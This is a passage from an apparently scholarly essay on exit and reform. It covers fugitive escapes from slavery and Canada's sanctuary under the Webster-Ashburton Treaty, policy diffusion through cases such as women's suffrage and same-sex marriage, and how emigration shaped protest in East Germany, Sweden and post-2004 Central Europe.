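A small drop in the chance of staying free can be enough to deter an escape. In the first section's example, a person leaves only if *q* is above about 0.53. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of reaching free soil and a 95% chance of staying free there. Then *q* is 0.57, and the person leaves. If the Act cuts the chance of staying free to 85%, *q* drops to 0.51 and the person stays. Most of those who cross the border still keep their freedom, as Pinsker found, but fewer people try. The Act may also have raised *k*, the burden of the attempt, for anyone who now felt they had to go on to Canada.

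The 35% is an upper figure, and the effect elsewhere was much smaller. In Richmond the discount against Charleston narrowed from about 10% to 6.5% in the late 1850s, a relative gain of only about 4%. The census is consistent with an overall fall in escapes: at the 1850 rate, about 1,250 people would have escaped in 1860, but the census counted 803. However, the estimated risk in Missouri rose to 0.43%, and the *National Anti-Slavery Standard* warned at the time that the returns might be incomplete.

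### Why Canada held

Canada also came close to sending fugitives back. In 1841 Nelson Hackett fled from Arkansas to Canada West on his owner's horse, taking a coat, a gold watch and another man's saddle. Canada would not return him for being a slave, so his owner, Alfred Wallace, had him charged with theft. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *Nelson Hackett* describes the charge as a way around the sanctuary Canada provided. Hackett begged to stay, and in a petition quoted in the Dictionary of Canadian Biography he predicted that he would be tortured so badly that "to hang him at once would be mercy".

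In January 1842 the new governor, Sir Charles Bagot, ordered Hackett's surrender. According to the Nelson Hackett Project's *Sir Charles Bagot*, he justified the order on the grounds that Hackett was guilty, although no court had tried him. Officials carried out the order quietly, and nobody knows for certain what became of Hackett.

That August, Britain and the United States signed the Webster-Ashburton Treaty, whose tenth article covered extradition for murder, robbery, forgery and a few other crimes. Abolitionists feared it would lead to many false charges against fugitive slaves. Nelson Hackett Project's *Hackett and the Webster-Ashburton Treaty* describes their campaign to exempt fugitives. The British negotiator, Lord Ashburton, told them the American Senate would never ratify such an exemption, and the House of Commons voted it down by 59 to 25.

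But the foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, made promises that served much the same purpose. Britain would not return anyone for taking what he needed to escape, such as a horse. Requests had to come from the American federal government rather than a slave state, and London would review each one. If owners abused the article, Britain would cancel it.

Officials in the Bahamas soon applied the treaty strictly. Florida sent them an indictment and asked them to surrender a fugitive accused of murder. They replied that they needed to see the evidence itself, since what counted as murder in Florida might not be murder under British law.

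The hardest case came in 1860. While escaping from Missouri in 1853, John Anderson had fatally stabbed Seneca Digges, a farmer who was trying to seize him, as Missouri law allowed. Missouri wanted Anderson for murder and, "ostensibly at least", not because he was a slave, according to *An Early Extradition Controversy*. The Court of Queen's Bench in Toronto ruled by two to one that the treaty required his surrender. The presiding judge, John Beverley Robinson, had refused to return fugitives in 1819.

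The dissenting judge, Archibald McLean, would not treat Digges's attempt to enslave a man as a lawful arrest. British abolitionists obtained a writ from a court in London, but a second Toronto court acted before it could take effect. In February 1861 that court freed Anderson because the warrant holding him did not properly charge him with murder. Its chief justice was William Henry Draper. As attorney general, Draper had turned down the first request for Hackett, and he had asked in the legislature whether a man whom the law treated as property could commit a crime.

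So fugitives' safety in Canada rested partly on a badly drafted warrant, but they were still much safer there than in Ohio. The treaty obliged Canada to return people only for listed crimes, which did not include running away. Canadian judges tested the evidence by their own law, whereas a commissioner in Cincinnati had to accept papers from a Kentucky court. Federal marshals could arrest people in Ohio but had no authority across the Detroit River. Britain could also threaten to withdraw from the treaty, while Ohio was bound by the Constitution's fugitive slave clause.

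Ohio residents and officials did resist the return of fugitives. In 1857 neighbours with pitchforks helped rescue Addison White, a fugitive from Kentucky who was living in Mechanicsburg, and local officers arrested the federal marshals who came after his helpers. Governor Salmon P. Chase and President James Buchanan met in secret and agreed to drop all charges, and the residents paid White's owner for his freedom. Yet 22 of the 38 federal renditions between 1855 and 1860 took place in Cincinnati. In 1856 Margaret Garner killed her daughter there to keep her from being returned to slavery in Kentucky.

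The first section's point about coordination applies here. The United States had sixteen free states after 1850, but the Constitution required all of them to return runaways, so Canada, a single colony outside it, was more useful to a runaway than several free states.

### Witnesses, Anthony Burns and the states

Fugitives changed northern opinion by describing what they had fled from. Massachusetts let them speak, but it was not safe enough for the best-known ones. Frederick Douglass escaped from Maryland in 1838 and published his life story in Massachusetts in 1845. Because the book named his owner, he left for Britain to avoid capture, and friends there bought his freedom. In 1850 slave catchers came to Boston for William and Ellen Craft, who also moved to England, where William published their story.

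In 1854 the abolitionist Benjamin Drew travelled through Canada West collecting accounts from people who had escaped slavery and could now talk without fear. In the National Humanities Center's extracts, William Howard says he stopped for a while in the free states but moved on because his friends were in Canada. Harriet Beecher Stowe, who had learned about slavery partly from fugitives in Cincinnati, wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* in response to the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. Few such books could circulate openly in the South. They mainly influenced northern voters, who owned no slaves but could decide whether their own towns would return fugitives.

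Blackett counts at least 168 meetings protesting the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, the first held by Black residents of northern cities. In Springfield, Massachusetts, 44 people signed a pledge to defend one another against slave catchers.

Anthony Burns had escaped by sea from Virginia and was working in Boston when his owner intercepted a letter Burns had sent to his brother. Officers arrested him in May 1854. A crowd tried to break into the courthouse, and a deputy marshal died in the fight. The commissioner ruled for the owner, and soldiers marched Burns to the harbour past tens of thousands of people. Supporters bought his freedom within a year, and he later became a pastor in Canada.

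The businessman Amos Lawrence wrote that he and other conservatives had "waked up stark mad Abolitionists". But Burns's arrest coincided with the passage of the Kansas-Nebraska Act, which opened western land to slavery and angered the same people, so it is hard to say how much of the change his arrest caused. In 1855 Massachusetts passed one of the strongest personal liberty laws, and federal officials never again returned anyone from New England under the Fugitive Slave Act.

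Other states used their own courts against slave catchers. A Pennsylvania judge sentenced George Alberti, a Philadelphia slave catcher, to ten years for kidnapping a free-born baby, though Alberti later received a pardon. At least eighteen slaveholders faced charges such as assault or false imprisonment. Wisconsin's supreme court declared the 1850 Act void after a crowd freed Joshua Glover from a Milwaukee jail, but the United States Supreme Court overruled that decision in 1859. Northern states were now claiming the right to ignore federal law, while southern politicians, who usually defended states' rights, demanded more federal power.

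### A symbol or a real loss

When southern states left the Union in the winter of 1860–61, several cited the free states' failure to return fugitives as a reason. Georgia's declaration called the fugitive slave law "a dead letter". This is puzzling because very few enslaved people had escaped from Georgia and South Carolina, while the states that had lost the most, such as Delaware and Maryland, did not secede.

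Many historians have concluded that the Act was mainly symbolic. James McPherson wrote that southerners wanted it "less for practical advantage than as a matter of principle", because northern help to runaways insulted their honour. About a thousand escapes a year from an enslaved population of over three million could not have been worth a national crisis. Even Jefferson Davis of Mississippi doubted that the Act would be enforced well enough to bring much benefit.

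Hummel and Weingast disagree. In 1850 Senator Butler of South Carolina put the border states' losses from escapes at up to $200,000 a year. That is the price of about 170 young men at $1,200 each. The census implies more escapes than that, so his figure does not look inflated. The risk of escape caused a larger loss by lowering the price of every slave who stayed, and it gave owners near the free states a reason to sell people further south. Between 1830 and 1860 slaves fell from 23% to under 13% of Maryland's population and from 17.5% to under 10% of Missouri's. Deep South politicians worried that states with few slaves would eventually stop voting to protect slavery.

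The debate over compensation supports this reading. Thomas Pratt of Maryland proposed an amendment requiring the federal treasury to pay owners whenever northern hostility prevented the return of a fugitive. If southerners had wanted only an admission that they were right, it would have given them that as well as money. Hopkins Turney of Tennessee objected that it would "emancipate the slaves of the border States" at public expense, since owners would no longer bother to stop escapes. The amendment failed.

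Hummel and Weingast also think the vote was a test. Northern Democrats had repeatedly voted to ban slavery from land taken from Mexico, and southerners needed to know whether they could still rely on them. A northern politician could show that he was reliable by voting for an Act his own voters hated. Northern Democrats in Congress voted 27 to 16 for the Act, but many northern members stayed away, so it remained rather unclear whether southerners could rely on them.

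The symbolic and economic explanations are therefore less opposed than they first seem. Escapes cost the border states money, and the deep South treated the Act as a measure of northern intentions. Wingert argues that by 1860 slaveholders had obtained nearly everything they asked for from Congress, the president and the Supreme Court, but reluctant commissioners and hostile towns still frustrated them. Many concluded that slavery could not be secure in any country that allowed local dissent.

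### Exit and the end of slavery

Escape could not have ended slavery by itself. The highest estimate is 3,000 escapes a year, while natural increase added about 75,000 people a year to the enslaved population in the 1850s. Some Maryland owners responded to the risk of escape by promising freedom after a fixed term to slaves who did not run. But others sold people to the cotton states, where escape was much harder, and the politicians who represented these owners asked for the 1850 Act.

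The stronger claim is that runaways helped start the war that ended slavery. They forced northerners to choose between obeying the law and protecting a neighbour, and northern resistance to the law helped convince southern leaders to secede. The quarrel over slavery in the western territories probably mattered more, and might have led to war even without fugitives. Nobody in 1850 planned to end slavery this way, and if the southern states had stayed in the Union, slavery could have lasted for decades more.

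Once the war began, the free border moved south with the Union army. In May 1861 three enslaved men rowed to Fort Monroe in Virginia, and its commander, General Benjamin Butler, refused to return them to their owner. Several hundred thousand people followed them to Union lines during the war. Refuge was sometimes only a night's walk away, so mothers with children could go too. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union forces, including Addison White. Congress repealed the 1850 Act in June 1864.

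Delaware gives the least support to the idea that exit reforms the places people leave. Its slaves had the best odds of escape in the country, and by 1860 they made up less than 2% of its population. Yet its legislators would not take up Lincoln's offer to pay owners for freeing them, and in 1865 they voted against the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery that December.

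## How reforms pass from one jurisdiction to another

Delaware kept slavery for 85 years after neighbouring Pennsylvania began to abolish it. Governments can ignore a neighbour's reform for generations, so anyone who claims that good examples spread should explain how.

Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for cases where a government bases a decision on what other governments have already done. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018) uses much the same definition. A government may copy a policy it has seen succeed elsewhere, compete with its neighbours for people and money, respond to voters who compare it with those neighbours, or give in to a stronger state.

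### Imitation and competition for people

One jurisdiction will imitate another's reform only if its people can see the result and agree that it is a success. They often can't agree about moral reforms, because people who disagree about the reform also disagree about what a good result would be. A man who thought it wrong in principle for women to vote had no reason to change his mind when elections in Wyoming ran smoothly. But many opponents also predicted specific harms, such as neglected children and quarrels between husbands and wives, and the experience of a neighbouring jurisdiction could prove them wrong. That experience is more persuasive if voters think the people there are like them.

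Competition between jurisdictions depends on people moving between them. *Yardstick competition and spatial spillovers of economic infrastructure* (2026), a study of Cameroon's regions, recounts the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 argument that mobile citizens "vote with their feet" by choosing the place whose taxes and services suit them best. Such competition spreads a moral reform only if the people who benefit can move and the government expects to gain more from them than it loses by the reform. Brandenburg's offer to skilled Huguenots met those conditions, but Brandenburg soon lost interest in poor Huguenots.

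Competition for capital can also block a reform. In the early twentieth century, American states hesitated to restrict child labour partly because cotton mills could move to a state with looser laws.

### Yardstick competition

Yardstick competition, in which voters judge their government by comparing it with its neighbors, doesn't require anyone to move. *Incumbent behavior* (Besley and Case, 1995) applies this to taxes. Voters cannot easily tell whether a tax rise comes from higher costs or from a bad governor. But if costs have gone up across the region, taxes in neighboring states should have gone up too.

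Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of governors are wasteful and that costs rise across the region with chance 0.4. Either cause pushes taxes up. A voter who sees only her own bill rise should put the chance that her governor is wasteful at

0.3 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 52%

When a voter's taxes rise, the chance that her governor is wasteful drops to 38% if taxes in neighbouring states have also risen. If they have not, higher costs cannot be the reason, and she knows that her governor is wasteful. A governor who wants another term therefore watches what neighbouring governors do. Besley and Case (1992), a working paper that tested this on American states from 1960 to 1988, reports that neighbouring states' taxes affected both a governor's chance of re-election and the taxes he set.

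Yardstick competition works unusually well for taxes, because voters pay them and can compare the amounts. A cruel practice often falls on people who cannot vote. In 1870 a woman in Nebraska could compare her position with that of a woman across the border in Wyoming, but she could not vote Nebraska's politicians out. Yardstick competition spreads a moral reform only if the victims can vote or other voters care how the government treats them. It also needs real elections. According to the Cameroon study, officials who face weak electoral pressure may use their office for private gain instead.

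### Pressure from a stronger state

A powerful government can push a reform on a weaker one that does not want it. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and spent decades pressing other countries to do the same. In 1850 British warships seized slave ships inside Brazilian harbours, and within months Brazil passed an effective ban on the trade, though it kept slavery itself until 1888.

Reforms spread by pressure only when a strong state wants them and has some hold over a weaker one, such as an army, a trade agreement or aid. More than a hundred countries have adopted quotas for women in parliament, including many where women have low status. Peacekeeping missions and the wish to please aid donors account for much of this. A government that reforms to satisfy outsiders may do the minimum, or reverse the reform once they lose interest.

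### Women's suffrage from Wyoming to Appenzell

On 10 December 1869 the all-male legislature of Wyoming Territory gave women the vote. The territory had roughly six adult men for every adult woman, and some legislators hoped the publicity would attract settlers. Two years later the legislature voted to repeal the law, but the governor vetoed the repeal, and the legislature fell one vote short of overriding him.

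Utah Territory gave women the vote two months after Wyoming did. Polygamy had much to do with the decision, so the timing doesn't show that Utah was imitating Wyoming. Some members of Congress expected Mormon women to vote against polygamy, while Utah's leaders wanted to show that Mormon women were not oppressed. The women did not vote to end polygamy, and Congress took away their right to vote in 1887.

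Women's suffrage then spread slowly. Colorado adopted it in 1893, and Idaho and Utah, by then a state, did so in 1896. No other state followed for fourteen years, although women were voting in four western states without disaster. Washington adopted it in 1910, and California in 1911 by a margin of 3,587 votes. By the end of 1914 eleven states had full women's suffrage, all west of the Mississippi.

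A successful example was therefore not enough unless campaigners used it. Historians have long noted that suffragists argued from justice and from expediency. A research summary published by the National Science Foundation adds a third argument, that women in other states already voted, and suggests that it became more prominent over time. This is the best evidence for imitation in the American case, because it shows suffragists citing other states. Hopes of attracting settlers may have helped the reform in Wyoming, but they cannot explain its adoption in 1917 by New York, which had no shortage of people.

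In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. Its campaign grew out of branches of an American temperance organisation, whose envoy had toured the country in 1885. *The International History of the U.S. Suffrage Movement* (Marino, 2020) describes deep international connections in the American campaign too, which is usually told as a purely national story. Most Australian women gained the national vote in 1902, Finnish women in 1906 and Norwegian women in 1913. British women over 30 gained it in 1918, and the Nineteenth Amendment extended the vote across the United States in 1920 (EBSCO, *Women's suffrage*).

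The broadest statistical study of women's suffrage, *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, covers 133 countries from 1890 to 1990. It found that national political factors mattered less as the century went on and international links mattered more. This is probably partly because many colonies became independent after 1945 and gave men and women the vote together. By then a new state would have had to justify leaving women out. These states were following an international norm more than copying any one neighbour.

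Voters can resist a reform for decades after neighbouring countries adopt it. Germany, Austria, France and Italy all let women vote by 1946, but Switzerland had to change its constitution, which required a referendum in which only men could vote. In 1959 they rejected women's suffrage by 67% to 33%. The canton of Vaud adopted it for its own elections that same day, several other cantons followed, and in 1971 the men approved it nationally by 66% to 34%. The cantons' example seems to have influenced Swiss voters more than the example of neighbouring countries did. The half-canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, the last holdout, still refused it for local affairs in 1990, until the federal court overruled it.

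### Same-sex marriage since 2001

Denmark created registered partnerships for same-sex couples in 1989, and the Netherlands opened marriage to them on 1 April 2001. The table counts the countries where same-sex couples could marry, including Taiwan. It counts federal countries from the year the reform covered the whole country, and the United Kingdom from 2014, when the reform covered Great Britain.

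| End of year | Countries with same-sex marriage |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 |
| 2005 | 4 |
| 2010 | 10 |
| 2015 | 19 |
| 2020 | 28 |
| 2025 | 38 |

Nepal brings the number of countries with same-sex marriage to 39. Its Supreme Court ordered the government on 18 June 2026 to write marriage equality into law (Ellerton, *Nepal*, 2026). Couples there had been able to register temporarily since 2023, which is probably why Pew Research Center's *Key facts about same-sex marriage around the world* (2026) already lists Nepal under 2024. The total has grown by about two countries a year since 2005, without the acceleration one would expect if each new adoption made the next much more likely.

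Fernández and Lutter (2013), in *Supranational cultural norms, domestic value orientations*, found that European countries with stronger ties to international norms legalised same-sex marriage or partnerships sooner, as did countries with more secular values. Both results held after controlling for the parties in government and the number of gay and lesbian organisations. The study covered 29 countries from 1988 to 2009, 16 of which had such laws by the end, and estimated each country's chance of passing one in each year it had none. It measured a country's ties to international norms by its memberships of international organisations and the human rights treaties it had ratified.

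Proximity also seems to have had a real but rather weak effect on the spread of same-sex unions. Elkink and Grund (2019), in *Modelling Diffusion through Statistical Network Analysis*, followed 188 countries from 1999 to 2018 and found that these unions clustered among neighbours. Their estimate of the clustering fell by about a fifth, from 3.27 to 2.59, after they allowed for religion, life expectancy, women's share of parliamentary seats and several other factors. In a more conventional model of 2018 alone, the estimate fell from 0.09 to 0.03 and was barely distinguishable from zero. The two models use different scales, so their estimates are not comparable.

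Competition for people probably contributed little to the spread of same-sex marriage. Where it is legal, same-sex couples account for fewer than 4% of marriages each year, according to Pew Research Center, so few governments could expect much economic gain from allowing it. In the United States, however, 379 companies and business groups told the Supreme Court in 2015 that differing state laws made it harder to recruit and move staff.

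International courts played a larger part. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that the family rights in its treaty extend to same-sex couples, and courts in Ecuador and Costa Rica soon opened marriage to them. Nine Latin American countries now have marriage equality nationwide, according to Human Rights Watch's *Bolivia's First Same-Sex Marriage Is a Historic Step Forward* (2026). In Bolivia, where the constitution limits marriage to different-sex couples, two women married on 7 August 2026 after almost four years of litigation, but the ruling in their favour applies only to them.

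In Poland outside pressure achieved less. In November 2025 the European Union's top court ruled in favour of a couple whose German marriage Poland had refused to recognise. Polish registry offices began recording such marriages on 22 August 2026 (Watermark Out News, *Poland begins to legally recognize same-sex marriages from other countries*, 2026), but same-sex couples still cannot marry in Poland. In July the president had vetoed bills to extend their rights, and the country's constitutional tribunal had rejected recognition altogether. The reform seems to have spread by imitation among secular and friendly countries, and through the courts in some places where legislatures were unwilling.

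### Copying or a common cause

Neighbouring countries may adopt the same reform independently. For example, two countries might each legalise same-sex marriage when public support reaches 60%. If support starts at 40% in one and 36% in the other, and rises by two points a year in both because both are becoming less religious, the first will act after ten years and the second after twelve. To an observer, the second would seem to have copied the first.

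The surge in women's suffrage around 1918 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Germany, Austria and Poland all gave women the vote that November, as the old order collapsed in each of them at the end of the First World War. In the American West, a shortage of women may have made men in several territories readier to share the vote, regardless of what neighbouring territories did.

Researchers usually try to account for common causes and check whether neighbours still influence each other. Elkink and Grund found that they did, but did not account for public opinion about homosexuality or membership of the European Union, either of which could produce a geographic cluster of reforms. They think governments acted because people had learned from nearby countries, though they did not test this. Governments choose their trade and diplomatic partners, unlike their neighbours, and often choose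 ones that already resemble them, so the influence of these partners is harder to isolate.

Researchers can also look for evidence that fits only one explanation of how a reform spread. If yardstick competition explains why states copy each other's taxes, term-limited governors should copy less, because they can't run for re-election. If imitation explains a reform, its supporters should mention the place they are imitating. Kollman and Ayoub (2017), in *Teaching Democracies New Tricks*, argue that policymakers differ in whose example they follow. European governments took inspiration from countries around the world, whereas American politicians looked almost entirely to other American states. If so, researchers who consider only the distance between jurisdictions will miss much of the copying.

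### Waiting for a neighbour to go first

If governments learn from one another, each has a reason to let another take the risk of reforming first. Some German princes waited for a strong neighbour to turn Protestant before doing so themselves, though more for its protection than to learn from its experience.

Suppose a reform has a 50% chance of working, is worth 10 to a state if it works, and costs 3 to try. A state that tries it expects a net gain of 5 − 3 = 2. A state that waits while its neighbour tries it expects 5, because it can copy a success at no cost. If both wait, both get 0. Each would rather the other went first, and if neither knows what the other will do, in equilibrium each tries it with a probability of 40%. This leaves a 36% chance that neither tries it, although both would gain from a trial.

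In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that American states could serve as "laboratories" for new policies. In *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, Cai and Treisman (2007) note that judges have since used this idea to defend state control over matters from assisted suicide to jury procedure, and then challenge the idea. In *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, Callander and Harstad (2013; final version 2015) find a less obvious problem, using a model in which districts with different preferences decide both whether to experiment and which version of a policy to try.

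Districts would learn most if they tried fairly similar versions of a reform, since each could then use the others' results. Left to themselves, however, they choose versions their neighbours dislike. A neighbour that would happily copy a district's version has no reason to experiment, whereas one that dislikes it must run its own trial, and the district can fall back on that result if its own version fails. The districts end up with policies further apart than their real disagreements justify, and they learn little from each other's experiments.

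Callander and Harstad propose that a central government let the districts experiment first, then impose one policy on all of them. Each district would want its own policy chosen, so it would try harder and design something the others could accept. Callander told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that such guidance is "exactly what's needed to unleash the full power of laboratory innovation".

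American women's suffrage and same-sex marriage roughly followed this sequence, with state trials leading to a national rule in 1920 for suffrage and 2015 for marriage. But Vermont's legislators, who created civil unions in 2000, were obeying their own supreme court and had no national contest to win. The remedy also has a drawback that matters more for moral questions than for taxes. When the central government chooses the wrong policy, dissenting states can no longer refuse it, as northern states found in 1850 when Congress tightened the rules on returning people who had escaped slavery.

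A state may also delay a reform because it gets some of the benefit when its neighbors reform. *Source-sink cooperation dynamics constrain institutional evolution in a group-structured society* (2021) models this as institutional free-riding. For example, an American state with weak rules during the COVID-19 pandemic could benefit from the careful habits of people in stricter states nearby. A government that delays a moral reform suffers little itself, because most of the harm falls on the people it continues to mistreat.

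### Backlash and the spread of harmful policies

A reform in one jurisdiction can also alert opponents in others. In 1993 Hawaii's supreme court suggested that the state's ban on same-sex marriage might be unconstitutional. Opponents elsewhere feared that couples would marry in Hawaii and demand recognition at home. In 1996 Congress passed a law refusing federal recognition to same-sex marriages, and by 2012 voters in 31 states had approved constitutional amendments against same-sex marriage. Such amendments are much harder to repeal than ordinary laws. Hawaii adopted one of the first in 1998, before any American state had opened marriage to same-sex couples.

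South Africa legalised same-sex marriage in 2006, and none of the countries on its borders has followed. When Namibia's supreme court ruled in 2023 that the government must recognise certain marriages from abroad, including one from South Africa, parliament responded with legislation against them. Worldwide, nearly 100 countries ban same-sex marriage and 65 criminalise same-sex relationships, according to GZERO Media's *A world still divided on LGBTQ rights*. In Pew's surveys, 92% of Swedes and 2% of Nigerians supported legal same-sex marriage. Where nearly everyone thinks a practice is wrong, people will not see a neighbour's peaceful experience of it as a success.

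None of the four routes favours humane policies. In 1907 Indiana passed the first law for the compulsory sterilisation of people whom officials judged unfit to have children. California followed in 1909 and carried out more operations than any other state. In 1929 two American campaigners published a favourable report on about 6,000 of them, and German supporters cited it as proof that the policy worked. Denmark passed a similar law that year, Germany in 1933, and Sweden and Norway in 1934. German authorities sterilised roughly 400,000 people under their law. This was imitation after a visible success, but the people who judged it a success already supported sterilisation.

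Stronger states have imposed harmful laws too. Britain gave many of its colonies laws against sex between men, and several kept them after independence. In 2001 the British government repealed these laws in five of its remaining Caribbean territories, including Anguilla and the Cayman Islands. Trinidad and Tobago became independent in 1962 but kept a court in London as its highest court of appeal. ETV Bharat's *Top UK Appeals Court Rules Gay Sex Not A Crime* (2026) reports that in November 2026 that court struck down Trinidad's ban over the objections of Trinidad's government.

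## What departures do to reform at home

A reform that succeeds in one country still needs people to demand it in the next, and those people may already have left. Albert Hirschman, who fled Berlin in 1933 aged 18, had a personal reason to worry about this. Heins (2020) quotes a later preface in which Hirschman recalled that most young Jews emigrated like him and left a much weaker community behind. He did not believe that anyone could have protested effectively by then, but he suspected that his book on exit and voice truly originated in "a carefully repressed sense of guilt".

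### Safety valve or warning

Departures can weaken protest by removing people who would have led it and by giving everyone else a less dangerous alternative. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, applied this to the decades before the First World War, when tens of millions of Europeans sailed to America. The emigrants included many socialists, anarchists and reformers. In Italy, the socialist vote was lower where more people had emigrated. Absolutist rulers had often forbidden emigration, but nineteenth-century governments mostly allowed it because it relieved them of discontented subjects.

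Hirschman also thought this loss might have helped the people who stayed. Many of the countries that lost the most people were extending the vote at the same time, and he conjectured that their rulers may have felt safe enough to do so because the angriest subjects had gone. France does not fit this well, because all Frenchmen could vote from 1848 although few of them emigrated.

Turgot made the opposite argument, that rulers who fear losing people will treat them better. Hirschman compared two governments that had this fear. In the late 1950s Ireland was losing about 15 people in every thousand each year, mostly to England. Emigration became an election issue, and in 1958 the Irish parliament accepted, without opposition, a plan to develop the economy and keep people at home. East Germany was losing people to West Germany at the same time, and in 1961 it built the Berlin Wall.

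Irish governments had to win elections and East Germany's did not, which probably explains much of the difference. Even in Ireland the effect is uncertain, since emigration may have fallen in the 1960s mainly because Britain's economy was in trouble. The plan also dealt only with the economy, and Ireland kept its constitutional ban on divorce until the 1990s.

The threat to leave is most useful to people with money, who can use it to resist reform. Montesquieu welcomed movable wealth because it restrained princes. Hirschman pointed out that in his time owners often moved their capital abroad when a government planned to tax the rich or spread the gains of growth more fairly. This made such reforms harder to carry out and sometimes stopped them.

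### East Germany before and after the Wall

About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, from a population of roughly 18 million. Workers rose against the government in June 1953, and Soviet tanks crushed the uprising. After that, an East German with a grievance could take a train to East Berlin and cross into the western half of the city, which was much safer than organising a strike.

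The Berlin Wall closed off most exit, but protest in East Germany did not grow for a long time afterward, so exit was not the only thing holding it back. The secret police watched known critics closely, and the government could still get rid of people. In 1976 it let the singer Wolf Biermann go on a concert tour of West Germany and then refused to let him return. West Germany also paid for the release of more than 30,000 political prisoners, most of whom moved there. Unlike Polish dissidents, who became foreigners when they went abroad, East Germans became citizens of another German state with the same language. East Germany therefore kept losing potential opposition leaders, and its opposition was weaker than Poland's.

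Exit and protest grew together in East Germany in 1989, though they had previously seemed to be alternatives. Hirschman (1993) returned to the subject in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* because these events did not fit his original model. In September, Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and thousands more crowded into the West German embassy in Prague. On Monday evenings in Leipzig, people gathered outside a church and shouted "We want out", and others began to answer "We're staying here". A Berlin newspaper reported in early September that the two groups marched separately.

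Activists told Hirschman in 1992 that the slogan "We're staying here" had been partly a threat, meaning that the government would not get rid of them. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the police did not shoot. The Wall opened a month later, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

Earlier emigrants had mostly left quietly, one family at a time. In 1989 East Germans could watch the departures on West German television, which showed that the government was losing control. The departures also alarmed people who wanted to stay and reform the country, since their friends, doctors and colleagues were leaving. After years of keeping quiet, these loyal citizens had a reason to march.

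The sociologist Carol Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that leaving together is often the only form of collective action open to ordinary people under governments like East Germany's. On that view, the people in the Prague embassy were already protesting.

East Germany is only one case, and Mikhail Gorbachev's unwillingness to send Soviet troops may have mattered more than anything East Germans did. Comparing counties within it is therefore useful. Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim (2003) found that protest in 1989 was larger in counties with more departures, but smaller again where very many people had left, presumably because too few friends and colleagues remained to organise it. Pfaff's book *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006) centres its account of the revolution on the interaction between exit and voice.

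### Exit visas after 1983

*A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025) measures the effects of an earlier East German attempt to use emigration as a safety valve. Under international pressure, the government loosened its emigration rules in late 1983, and an additional 65,200 people left.

Anyone who wanted to leave legally had to apply for an exit visa, and officials usually rejected the first application to see how determined the applicant was. Applicants and their relatives could lose their jobs or university places. The visa system was therefore a good way to find opponents, because only someone thoroughly unhappy would go through with it. Many applicants tried to prove that they were not worth keeping by tying white ribbons to their car aerials, refusing to vote, or repeatedly breaking the law.

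*A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* compares changes in counties that lost many people after the reform with changes in counties that lost few. At first the policy seemed to work, as all kinds of crime fell in the counties with more emigration. Ordinary crime stayed lower there, but several years later political crimes connected with the border rose sharply as more people tried to cross illegally. Petitions about emigration also suggest that this rise came from a growing wish to leave among people who had stayed.

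Departures increased demand to leave, partly because emigrants could help relatives and friends follow them and partly because neighbours saw that confronting the government got people out. The government suppressed public discussion of emigration, so this knowledge spread by word of mouth, and demand grew most in places that had already lost people. An internal government report estimated that each permitted exit produced "one or two new applicants".

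If that estimate was right, the policy could not succeed. Suppose 10,000 people are waiting for visas and the government lets 1,000 go. If each departure produces 1.5 new applicants, the queue grows to 10,500. It shrinks only if each departure produces fewer than one new applicant.

Most people in the growing queue wanted to leave East Germany, not to reform it. But they had learned to defy the government in public, and in September 1989 people who wanted to leave were among the first to protest on the streets of Leipzig.

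Governments still use the method. About 79% of autocracies restrict their citizens' foreign travel in some way, compared with 4% of democracies.

### Frost and emigration in Sweden

More than a million Swedes emigrated to the United States between the mid-nineteenth century and the 1920s. In *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (2019), the economists Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz studied how this emigration affected politics in the places they left.

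Simply comparing places with high and low emigration would be misleading, because people may have left a district for reasons, such as poverty or harsh landowners, that could also have made its politics more radical. Karadja and Prawitz therefore looked for departures that had nothing to do with local politics. Severe frosts in the 1860s ruined harvests in some districts and set off the first large wave of emigration. A family ruined by frost was more likely to leave if it lived near an emigration port, because the journey was cheaper. The first emigrants wrote home and helped others to follow, so the combination of frost and a nearby port predicted how many people a district would lose over the next half-century.

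Frost might change a district's politics on its own, and so might being near a port. Karadja and Prawitz therefore controlled for each and used only the additional emigration that the two produced together.

Emigration made the people who stayed more demanding. In districts that lost more people for these reasons, a larger share of those remaining joined the labour movement and took part in strikes. They were also more likely to vote, and to vote for the left. Their local governments spent more on welfare and were more likely to adopt representative councils.

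The most likely explanation is that the threat to leave gave workers more power. A farm labourer with a brother in Minnesota could refuse bad terms because his employer knew he could leave. The labour scarcity that emigration caused, or the money and political ideas that emigrants sent home, could also be the reason. The frost design shows that emigration caused the change, but it is weaker evidence of how. The national government was worried enough to set up an inquiry in 1907, which collected letters from emigrants about why they had left.

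### Central and Eastern Europe since 2004

Between 2004 and 2013, eleven formerly communist countries joined the European Union, and many of their citizens moved west to work. By 2019 about 8.8 million of them lived in the fifteen older member states, equal to 8.5% of the population of the countries they had left. Auer and Schaub (2024) argue in *Mass Emigration and the Erosion of Liberal Democracy* that this emigration weakened democracy in the region.

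In a survey that has interviewed about 430,000 people across Europe since 2002, emigrants scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than citizens of the same country who had stayed, on a measure of acceptance of gay people and openness to immigration. This gap was larger than the gap in age or education, although emigrants were on average 8.5 years younger and had 1.2 more years of schooling.

Emigrants who had only just arrived in the West were already much more liberal than people at home, and they became only slightly more so with time. Living there therefore does not seem to be the main cause of the difference. Emigrants were also more liberal than people in the big cities of their own countries.

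About 7% of emigrants vote in elections at home, compared with 58% of people who stay. Auer and Schaub estimate that liberal parties lose half a million votes in each round of elections as a result. Democratic quality in the region rose towards western levels until about 2004, then began to fall. Higher emigration in one year predicted lower democratic quality afterwards.

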